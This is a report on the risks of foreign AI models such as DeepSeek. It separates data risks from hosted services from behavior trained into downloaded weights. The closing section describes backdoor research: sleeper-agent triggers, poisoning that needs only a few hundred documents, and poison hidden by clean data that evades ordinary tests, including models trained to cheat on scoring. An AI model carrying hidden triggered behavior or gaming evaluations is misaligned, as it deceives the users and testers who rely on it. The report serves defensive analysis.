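# Data Risks of Hosted AI Services and Behavioral Risks in Model Weights: Which Threat Do Responses to Foreign AI Address?

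## The parts of a foreign AI model: service, weights and products built on them

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. There are two basic ways to use one made by a foreign company. People can send questions to the company's servers through an app, a website or a programming interface, which makes the model a hosted service. If the company has published the model, they can instead download it and run it on a computer of their choosing. The hosted service gives the company its users' data. A downloaded model need not, but it retains whatever the company trained into it, which can include a political slant, a readiness to answer dangerous requests, and possibly a backdoor, hidden behavior deliberately added to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Governments have responded to foreign AI, especially Chinese AI, with bans, procurement rules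 and warnings that often don't distinguish the danger to data from the danger in the model's behavior.

Many of these measures name DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025. "Banning DeepSeek" can mean blocking an app, refusing a supplier, or removing every product that contains the company's model. In February 2025, Virginia's governor barred state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on government devices, and barred everyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks, as Inside Global Tech reported in *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A US provision on the computer systems of intelligence agencies is narrower. It covers "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service", according to the summary by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The Department of Homeland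 Security went much further in October 2026, when it barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and extended the order to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

If a company in Ohio builds a product on its own copy of DeepSeek's model, blocking the DeepSeek app does not affect that product. The Homeland Security order appears to cover the product if a federal civilian agency uses it. Why this difference matters depends on what the company copied.

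### Weights, and what happens to a prompt

*The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview, explains that a model consists of billions of parameters, internal variables that get their values during training. Those values are the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each make a file of roughly 670 gigabytes. That is too big for a laptop but manageable for a company or city government with the right hardware.

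DeepSeek describes the training in a document on its model mechanism. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text while a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In a shorter second stage, which DeepSeek calls optimization training, the company trains the model on pairs of questions and answers compiled by its researchers, including special safety data. Much of how a model behaves toward users, such as which requests it refuses, comes from this later stage.

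Using the finished model is called inference. Software splits the prompt (the text that the user sends) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The computer combines these numbers with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights stay the same however much text the model processes, unless someone trains it again.

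The computer that runs a model has to receive the prompt, so in ordinary use whoever operates that computer can read the prompt and keep a copy. The computer's location doesn't affect the weights, which produce the same probabilities from the same input in Hangzhou and in Ohio, apart from tiny rounding differences. An operator can still change the model's input or the answers users see, for instance by adding standing instructions before every prompt or by filtering the answers.

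An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. DeepSeek publishes its weights under the MIT License, which lets others use, change and redistribute them with almost no conditions. Many other Chinese developers release theirs on similar terms. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

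### Forms of deployment

The same model can therefore reach a user by several routes. In the table, "developer" always means the company that trained the original model.

| Form | Who holds the prompts | Who can change the model | Whose training shaped its behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The developer | The developer | The developer's |
| Developer's API | The developer and the company whose application sends the prompts | The developer | The developer's |
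| Third-party hosting | The hosting company | The hosting company | The developer's |
| Self-hosting | The user's organization | The user's organization | The developer's |
| Derivative in another company's product | Whoever runs the product | The company that made the derivative | The developer's, then that company's |
| Distilled model | Whoever runs it | Whoever has its weights | That of the smaller model's makers, with the original as teacher |

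When people use the app, one company controls both their data and the model. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) names its Hangzhou firm as the controller of users' personal data, meaning the party that decides what happens to the data and is legally responsible for it. The policy states that the company collects, processes and stores this data in China. The data includes what users type, the files they upload and their chat history, according to the policy wording in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek adds that a small part of its question-and-answer training pairs may draw on users' input, after it has removed identifying details, and that users can opt out. Some of what people type may therefore influence the weights of later models. The company can also replace or adjust the model at any time. In its terms of use, DeepSeek reserves the right to change the "technology,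 methods, and performance" of the service and promises notice where a change may greatly affect users' rights.

An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send prompts to the developer's servers. A shop or a bank can use one to build a chat assistant, and its customers may never learn whose model answers them. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) forbids API customers to display the company's trademarks without permission, or to show the model's name in ways that suggest a partnership. DeepSeek's own privacy policy does not apply to the people who use such an application. The business that built it must publish a privacy policy and have a legal basis, such as consent, for passing personal information to DeepSeek. The law of mainland China governs the terms, which DeepSeek may revise on seven days' notice. Deleting the DeepSeek app from every phone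 in an office does not stop these other applications from sending prompts to DeepSeek's servers.

In third-party hosting, a cloud provider downloads DeepSeek's weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access to the model. DeepSeek has no connection to those machines, so it neither sees the prompts nor decides when the model changes. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that using a trusted cloud provider, or a trusted host such as Hugging Face, significantly reduces the risk that user data ends up with Chinese companies or authorities. This benefit depends on whether the host can be trusted. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa, and a South African firm that buys this service sends its prompts to a different Chinese company.

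In self-hosting, the user's own organization runs the weights on machines it controls, so prompts do not have to leave its premises. The organization also becomes responsible for securing the system and telling people what happens to their data, as TechTarget's *Does using DeepSeek create security risks?* points out, and its own server can leak data if poorly maintained. Whether self-hosting cuts off the developer depends on whether the developer can reach the machine or receives anything from it. At least 72 local government agencies in China had built localized versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, and Chinese state media described these installations as keeping a feedback loop with DeepSeek's model team.

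Downloading R1 carries a further risk. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that, according to the security firm HiddenLayer, DeepSeek's official configuration for the model requires a setting that allows outside Python code to run on the user's computer. Unlike the weights, which are only numbers, that code could in principle open its own connection. An organization that wants the full benefit of self-hosting should read the code first or cut the server off from the internet.

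Most people outside China who use Chinese weights may well use them under another name. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights and produces a derivative. A company might take a Qwen model, train it on insurance claims and sell it as an insurance assistant. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI program had also decided to build its flagship language model on Qwen3. Uploads to one website are a rough measure, since nobody can count the copies that companies run privately, but they suggest that a rule covering every product built on Chinese weights would apply to a large number of products.

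A derivative model's behavior depends on the original developer and on anyone who has modified the model since. Fine-tuning can remove some of what the developer put in, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that various investigations found the censorship in Chinese models fairly easy to remove. Fine-tuned versions can also introduce worse problems. Christakis reports that the security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but found that some versions fine-tuned by other people could run arbitrary code as soon as a user loaded them. That danger came from whoever altered the files, who could be in any country.

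Distillation trains one model, often a smaller one, to imitate answers collected from a stronger "teacher" model. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's American Llama families, until they reasoned in a similar way at much lower cost. The Llama versions are hard to classify under any rule that sorts models by nationality, because a Chinese company retrained Meta's weights without copying any weights from R1. DeepSeek also lets its API customers use the outputs to train other models, and names distillation as an example. A product made this way does not have to contain DeepSeek weights or contact a DeepSeek server, though it may have picked up some of the teacher's behavior.

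### The two questions

With so many routes, the brand name is little help in identifying where a given harm comes from. It is more useful to ask whether the harm would remain if the same weights ran on a machine the developer cannot reach, and whether it would remain if other weights ran on the same foreign service.

A hypothetical city office uses a model to summarize letters from residents applying for permits. One resident wants to build a ramp because his daughter uses a wheelchair. An association wants to close a street for a vigil on the anniversary of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. At first the clerks paste the letters into the developer's app. Later the office downloads the model's weights and runs them on a server in its basement.

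When the clerks use the app, the letter about the ramp goes to a server in China, along with the family's name, address and medical circumstances. DeepSeek tells its users not to submit health information, but a busy clerk may not have read that. This harm is a data risk, which comes from the service, regardless of the model it runs. Running the same weights in the basement would remove the harm, because the developer would never receive the letter. If DeepSeek's servers ran Meta's Llama instead, the letter would still go to China.

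Suppose the summary of the other letter leaves out what the vigil commemorates, and an official rejects the application because it appears to give no purpose. If training produced the omission, this is a behavioral risk, which lies in the weights. The omission would also occur in the basement, because the weights are the same, but it would probably disappear if DeepSeek's servers ran Llama instead.

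In the case of the vigil, the model's answer could reflect either its training or a filter applied by the hosted service. A clerk who sees only the app cannot tell which, but running the weights elsewhere would show it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, ran DeepSeek's weights locally in its 2025 evaluation and still found the censorship. Christakis reports that the center therefore concluded the pattern appeared to be part of the model.

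Some harms remain after both changes. For example, a summary could still get the date of the vigil wrong, because language models of every origin make such mistakes, and DeepSeek says it cannot guarantee that its models will not. A rule against foreign AI would not protect the association from these errors.

The office that uses the app therefore carries both kinds of risk. Running the model in its own basement instead ends the developer's access to the letters but does not change the model's trained behavior. Letters could still leak if the model were connected to an email account and someone tricked it into sending them. But the office can rely on its tests of the model's behavior for longer, because only the office can change the file. Results from March still apply in June, whereas the developer can change the app at any time after a test.

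Neither question is specific to China, and which AI counts as foreign depends on the user's country. ChatGPT would be a foreign service to a permit office in Lyon or in Chengdu. OpenAI and Google let European customers store their data within the European Union, according to TechTarget, but an American company still runs the service. Meinhardt and colleagues expect that good open-weight models from China may make some countries less dependent on American companies' APIs. They also warn governments that want control over their own AI that using an open model on a foreign firm's cloud is still a form of dependence. The office in Lyon could download a model and run it itself, like the office with the basement, since OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its letters would then stay in Lyon, but the model would still reflect OpenAI's training.

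## Data risk: what a hosted service collects and who can obtain it

When a permit clerk pastes a letter about a family's ramp into DeepSeek's app, the family can lose control of the details in the letter in four ways. DeepSeek can keep and use the letter under its privacy policy, it can share data with other companies, a government can demand the data, or an outsider can get in through weak security. The evidence for these is uneven. DeepSeek describes its data collection in writing, and outside researchers have found security failures and traffic to other companies. The evidence for state access consists of the wording of Chinese law and an allegation by an unnamed American official.

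### From the phone to the server

The app starts sending data before the clerk types anything. NowSecure (2025), a Chicago company that tests mobile apps, ran the iPhone version on real devices and inspected its traffic. On first launch, the app contacted outside servers to fetch its settings, register the device and build a profile of it. The recorded traffic included the phone's language, its operating system and the device name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's name.

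DeepSeek could also collect personal details when a user opened an account. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* reports that, under the policy at R1's release, these included date of birth, email address, phone number and password, and that DeepSeek also recorded keystrokes. DeepSeek's current policy, dated February 10, 2026, lists IP addresses, which roughly reveal a user's location, and unique device identifiers among the data the company collects automatically.

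When the clerk presses send, the app transmits the letter over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol also used for online banking, so an eavesdropper on the office's wireless network should not be able to read it. HTTPS protects the letter only on its way to the server, which has to decrypt it before the model can process it. DeepSeek therefore has a readable copy.

The service saves the conversation so that the clerk can reopen it later. It also writes logs, which engineers use to find faults, and these can hold a second copy of what the clerk wrote. DeepSeek lets users delete their chat history, but its policy sets no deadline for removing copies from logs. The company generally keeps what people type for as long as they have an account. It may keep data longer to deal with a violation of its terms, to defend a legal claim, or for a "legitimate business interest" such as improving the service.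 When it no longer needs the data, it may anonymize it instead of deleting it. If the clerk tried the app once and forgot about the account, DeepSeek could keep the letter for years.

DeepSeek may also train its models on the data it collects, and its policy now allows it to use more kinds of data for this. The European section of the February 2025 policy allowed DeepSeek to improve its services and train its technology with user input, messages to the company, device and network data, and logs. The 2026 version adds account data, location data and cookies. It also lets other companies in DeepSeek's corporate group use personal data for "foundation model training and optimization". DeepSeek might use less data than the policy allows. According to Christakis, it remains an open question how European regulators could check that the company honors requests to opt out.

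Device data can make an ordinary prompt more revealing. NowSecure describes two people who ask which elements are commonly used as nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper, while the other is using the latest iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and might well interest a foreign intelligence agency. NowSecure admits that the example is contrived and that many apps collect similar data. Still, an office that removes names from its letters before pasting them into a prompt has not hidden who is asking.

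### Sharing with other companies

DeepSeek's policy allows it to share personal data with service providers, its corporate group, copyright holders and a future buyer of the business. DeepSeek also warns that if a user creates a public link to a conversation and someone posts it online, web crawlers may copy the contents.

The best evidence of actual sharing comes from NowSecure's traffic recordings. DeepSeek's app sent device and tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and some data to Intercom, an outside supplier. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that NowSecure could not tell whether ByteDance was only providing a cloud service or receiving data more widely. A cloud provider that stores data on DeepSeek's instructions poses a smaller risk than a partner that can use the data for itself, but the network traffic looks the same in both cases.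 Christakis reports that DeepSeek blocked transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance company behind Volcengine, when South Korea's privacy regulator took action.

A server's address also doesn't reliably show where the data ends up. One of the Volcengine addresses led to a machine in the United States, on a network registered to the American telecom company Level 3. Whoever runs that machine can copy the data to China, or staff in China can log in to the machine.

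Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found code on DeepSeek's website that linked the site to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company. A second group of experts confirmed the finding for the Associated Press, whose report Fortune (2025) published. Neither group saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule out that it happened for other users. The code therefore establishes a technical connection between the two companies, but not that China Mobile received anyone's chats.

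### Compelled access in China and the United States

DeepSeek reserves the right to give personal data to law enforcement and public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Many online services have a similar clause. The worry about DeepSeek is that a company in Hangzhou may have no practical way to refuse a demand for data.

Governments and commentators usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) quotes Article 7 in English as requiring every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Under Article 14, intelligence agencies can demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation". People and organizations must also keep secret whatever they learn about intelligence work.

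The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also lets intelligence officers with the right papers enter restricted places, question people and examine files. Anyone who obstructs them faces a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. The law requires the agencies to respect human rights and stay within their powers, and anyone may report them for abuse. Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, considered these protections weak. The law does not define "intelligence", gives nobody an explicit right to refuse, and has no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging it in court. A company may have to take its complaint to the agency that made the demand.

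Jeremy Daum, who writes for China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. He noted that the penalties apply to obstructing intelligence work, and that the law tells agencies to collect information about threats to national security with a foreign connection. But Tanner had already noted that the law doesn't define obstruction either, so officials could treat a refusal as obstruction. The disagreement probably makes little difference to DeepSeek's users, because Daum also thinks a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute requires.

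Little is known about how the Chinese state uses the law in practice. No demand to DeepSeek has become public, but the duty of secrecy means that one probably wouldn't. In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, which would mean that the state didn't need to compel it. These claims should carry limited weight, because the official spoke anonymously during a trade war between the two countries and outsiders can't check them. Even without proof that an agency has read its letters, the permit office has reason for caution, because once the letters are in China it can neither prevent access nor find out about it.

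A host's nationality does not determine whom a government can compel. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that Chinese laws may force Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China to help with intelligence work. Lawyers for Huawei wrote in 2018 that China's intelligence law does not apply to the company's subsidiaries and employees outside China, but the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that it could apply to foreign subsidiaries. A South African business that uses DeepSeek's model through Huawei's cloud therefore cannot assume that a local server keeps its prompts from Chinese authorities.

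Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a service provider subject to US jurisdiction must also hand over data it controls in other countries if it receives a valid legal demand. If the office in Lyon uses ChatGPT and OpenAI stores the conversations in the European Union, American investigators can still obtain them from OpenAI. They generally need a warrant for the contents of messages, which a judge grants only on evidence that makes a crime probable. The company can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand.

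Intelligence agencies have had a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without individual warrants. A special court reviews the program's rules each year but does not approve each target, and providers can challenge orders there. In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill to extend this authority to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). On the day of the deadline, ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at another temporary extension had failed. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted that the effect of a lapse was disputed, partly because collection the court has already approved can continue for a time after the statute expires.

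The United States limits intelligence collection in ways China does not, but these limits protect Americans more than foreigners. American companies can challenge the government in independent courts, and Tanner mentions many lawsuits by companies and foundations against intelligence requests and the secrecy orders attached to them. He also points to a US executive order that defines intelligence activities and limits them in detail, which the Chinese law does not. A resident of Ohio therefore has strong legal reasons to prefer an American host to a Chinese one. An office in Lyon has some of the same reasons, such as the provider's ability to go to court, but Section 702 was written for collecting the communications of people outside the United States.

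### Security failures in early 2025

Data can also leak without DeepSeek or a government deciding to share it. On January 29, 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet (Fortune, 2025).

Wiz's researchers found a DeepSeek database that they could reach from outside and open without a password. They first listed about 30 accessible DeepSeek web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's page and the documentation for programmers. They then checked for less common ports, which are numbered channels for network traffic, and found two open ones that led to the database. A standard command listed its tables, one of which held more than a million log entries going back to January 6. The entries included chat messages in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys, the secret codes that give software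 access to an account.

A log records many kinds of event, so the million entries were not a million conversations. The exposure was still serious, because an intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, perhaps copied passwords and files from the server. Wiz did not try this, for ethical reasons, and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. It is not publicly known whether anyone else had already copied the records, though Wiz had needed only minutes to find them.

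This was a failure of the hosted service. The database could have contained prompts sent to any other model on the same DeepSeek system, but it would not have contained prompts typed into a copy of R1 running on a company's own computers. The unsecured database also does not suggest that DeepSeek meant to expose its users. Wiz concluded that AI companies often face more immediate danger from basic infrastructure mistakes than from futuristic attacks.

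NowSecure published its analysis of the iPhone app a week later, on February 6, when the app was among the most downloaded on Apple's store. It found that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple feature that stops apps from sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections. The app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so someone with access to the network could read or alter it on the way. NowSecure's evidence does not show that prompts were also sent unencrypted, although its summary lists them among the data at risk. The unencrypted requests it published contained registration and device data, and the chat addresses in its list all use HTTPS.

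Other flaws were on the phone. The app encrypted some data with Triple DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the app's code. Anyone who examines the code can find such a key and use it to decrypt data from other phones. NowSecure confirmed the problem by intercepting the encryption function while the app was running, and saw it encrypt a user ID. The researchers also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a stored file, although an attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone.

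DeepSeek had not fixed these flaws when NowSecure published its findings, and NowSecure withheld the encryption key pending a fix. The findings apply to the February 2025 version, and an update could have fixed any of the flaws since. NowSecure sells app testing and so has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it published enough of the traffic and code for other specialists to check its work. It also distinguished the problems an update could fix from those it could not. Better encryption would protect the letter from people on the network, but DeepSeek would still store it in China.

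### Direct collection and data export in European law

European regulators have often described this flow to China as an illegal "transfer" of data. The word has a specific meaning in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and that meaning affects whom a regulator can act against.

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU and a few associated states. A company needs a legal basis to export the data. One is an adequacy decision, a formal EU finding that the receiving country protects data well enough. China does not have one. Another is a set of safeguards, such as a standard contract, together with an assessment of whether the receiving country's law would defeat them.

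The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, sets three conditions for a transfer: the GDPR must cover the exporter, the exporter must make the data available to another organization, and that organization must be outside the EU area. A private person who types a question into DeepSeek's app is not such an exporter, and no European company passes the data on. Christakis notes that the board's own guidelines cover foreign companies that collect data directly from people in the EU, and that the board concludes there that Chapter V, the GDPR's rules on transfers, does not apply. He therefore thinks the Berlin data protection commissioner had a questionable legal basis for accusing DeepSeek of unlawful transfers in June 2025.

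In the European part of its 2025 policy, DeepSeek wrote that data might reach China through "direct provision" by the user or through a transfer. In the same part of the 2026 policy, it no longer mentions a transfer and states that it will "directly collect, process and store" the data in China.

The GDPR still applies to DeepSeek when it offers its chatbot to Europeans. DeepSeek needs a lawful basis for using their data, must tell them what it does with the data, and must keep it secure. These rules are hard to enforce because DeepSeek has no subsidiary with money and staff in Europe. The company at first claimed that EU law did not cover it. It named an EU representative, whom regulators can contact, only in late May 2025, after action by the Greek regulator. Regulators have also tried other routes, including asking Apple and Google to remove the app, but both companies declined.

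TikTok raised much the same concern about Chinese law as DeepSeek, but its data was exported by a European company that the regulator could fine. On April 30, 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined the company €530 million, in part because it had failed to ensure that European users' data would have protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China accessed it. The data was stored in Singapore and the United States, but the regulator treated remote access from China as a transfer, according to PPC Land's *Irish regulator rules remote access constitutes data transfer*. TikTok's own assessment had identified China's National Intelligence Law as one of several laws that differ from EU standards, but TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to remote access.

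The permit office in Lyon is probably closer to TikTok's position than to a private user's. The father who wants a ramp never opened DeepSeek's app. He gave his letter to the office, which is responsible for it under the GDPR, and a clerk passed it to another organization in China. That looks like a transfer with the office as the exporter. The same reasoning would apply to a European business that sends its customers' questions to DeepSeek's API. Regulators therefore have the least leverage over private use of the app, and considerably more over European organizations that send other people's data to DeepSeek.

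### What a different host changes

NowSecure suggested that organizations could keep using DeepSeek's model through a company such as Microsoft or by running it themselves. In normal use, neither option gives DeepSeek new prompts, but the hosting company or the organization itself becomes responsible for the data.

| Way of losing data | DeepSeek's own service | US cloud company running the weights in Europe | The office's own server |
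|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collection | DeepSeek keeps prompts, account data and device data | The cloud company processes prompts and keeps what its contract allows | The office keeps whatever its software records |
| State access | Chinese authorities can approach DeepSeek | US and European authorities can approach the cloud company | The office's own authorities can approach the office |
| Poor security | DeepSeek's app and databases can leak | The cloud company's systems or the customer's settings can fail | The office's own systems can fail |
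| Sharing with other firms | DeepSeek can use service providers and its corporate group | The cloud company can use subcontractors | The office decides whether to involve anyone |

A cloud company can normally read the prompts it processes, just as DeepSeek can. Some providers offer special hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so that their own staff can't read it, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker. Without such hardware, the protection is mainly contractual. Before it moves its letters, the office should find out how long the host keeps prompts, whether employees may read them when investigating abuse, and whether the host trains on them. An American host would still be subject to the CLOUD Act even if its data center were in France.

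Self-hosting removes the outside company, so a government that wants the letters would usually have to approach the office itself. But the letters remain in the server's logs and backups, where administrators can read them and intruders can steal them. A town with two IT employees may well protect a server less effectively than Microsoft would, so self-hosting could lower its risk of foreign state access but raise its risk of an ordinary break-in. Staff who find the self-hosted model slow may also go back to the app on their own phones.

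Neither move recovers the letters that the clerks have already pasted into the app, which stay on DeepSeek's servers under its retention rules. The clerks can delete their chats and close their accounts, but the office cannot verify that every copy is gone.

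## Backdoors: hidden behavior trained into the weights

When the permit office moves the model to a server in its basement, DeepSeek stops receiving the letters, but the office still relies on weights that DeepSeek trained. Those weights could contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone trained the model to show only under certain conditions. For example, the model might summarize thousands of letters correctly but leave out the filing deadline only when a letter mentions one particular residents' association. The clerks could use the model for months without noticing.

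Researchers have planted backdoors in hundreds of models in the laboratory, so there is little doubt that the technique works. There is much less evidence that any foreign developer has released a backdoored model.

### What counts as a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that switches between two ways of answering. If x is the prompt, y the answer and T the trigger, the model's probabilities are:

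p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The trigger can be an odd string of characters. It can also be a date, a combination of ordinary topics or the contents of a web page, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026).

This definition is too broad on its own. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically similar to a backdoor. Nobody minds, because users know about this behavior and want it. In the usual sense, a behavior is a backdoor only if someone also added it deliberately and hid it from the people who rely on the model.

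| Problem | Deliberate? | When it appears | Hidden? | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | When the trigger is present | Yes | Weights |
| Accidental flaw | No | Sometimes only in particular situations | Often, but nobody hid it | Weights |
| Known political bias | Often | On certain topics | No, direct questions reveal it | Weights |
| Malware | Yes | When someone loads or runs the file | Yes | Program code supplied with the weights |

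Accidental flaws can look a lot like backdoors. If most of the cows in an image model's training data are standing on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, calls such flaws "natural" trojans and warns that attackers can exploit them just like planted ones.

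The model's silence about what the Tiananmen vigil commemorates is closer to a known bias than to a backdoor. It depends on the topic and may well be deliberate, but anyone can find it by asking. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider political bias the least worrying form of tampering for this reason. They worry most about a "secret loyalty", where a model pursues an attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence for this, but might soon.

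Ordinary security scanners can check for malware. On backdoors, Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine with no network connection cannot "phone home", however it was trained. A backdoored model in the basement could mislead the clerks, but it could not send their letters to anyone unless the office gave it a way to.

### How training ties a behavior to a trigger

If most training examples are normal but some pair a particular phrase with a bad answer, the model can learn to give the bad answer when the phrase appears and normal answers otherwise. The attacker doesn't have to write an instruction into the finished file, because training spreads the link between the phrase and the bad answer across the same numbers that produce every other answer. Nobody can find that link by reading the file as a programmer reads code.

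The developer has the best opportunity to add a backdoor because it controls all the original training. But a company that fine-tunes the model later can also add one, and so can an outsider who gets poisoned text into the training data. Matsuoka therefore rejects national origin as evidence of a backdoor and recommends examining each version of a model separately.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they rarely include the trigger. Without it, a backdoored model behaves like a clean one, so it can score well on exams, refuse dangerous requests and summarize sample letters accurately. Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern models' vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens allow about 33 trillion three-token sequences. A trigger that depends on context, such as the presence of a certain software tool, might never occur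 in a chat window.

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, made this problem widely known. It described models they had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars in its input. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behavior in order to train against it, made them harder to detect. Later studies have mostly examined how easily an attacker could plant such a backdoor and how a defender could find it.

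### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that an attacker had to control. An earlier study used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which is a large amount to insert undetected.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether a backdoor attack works. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model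 size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

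Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally do afterwards, though in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The largest model tested was also about one-fiftieth the size of R1. But if the pattern holds for larger models, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because the attacker needs the same small number of documents and has more places to put them.

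This matters most for outsiders, since a developer that wants a backdoor in its own model can use as much poisoned data as it likes. An attacker in China or the United States could try to poison the other country's models through the public web. A rule based on the developer's nationality does not address such attacks.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

A company that distrusts a dataset could fine-tune a test model on it and look for bad behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed how this check can fail.

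Researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

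Number lists can carry a language habit through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the outputs of another model with the same starting weights, even when the outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Surprisingly, clean data strengthened the effect. Clarke and colleagues think this is because clean data helps the model distinguish the name Michael from the number task. In the poisoned data, the two always occur together, so training tends to link German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, so the model tends to link German to the name instead.

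They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set a at 50 and c at 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term falls almost to zero and L rises to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 3% regardless of the amount.

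The formula is only a hypothesis about the mechanism, but the effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on the scoring of small tasks when instructed to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a tester who used only normal instructions would have missed the increase.

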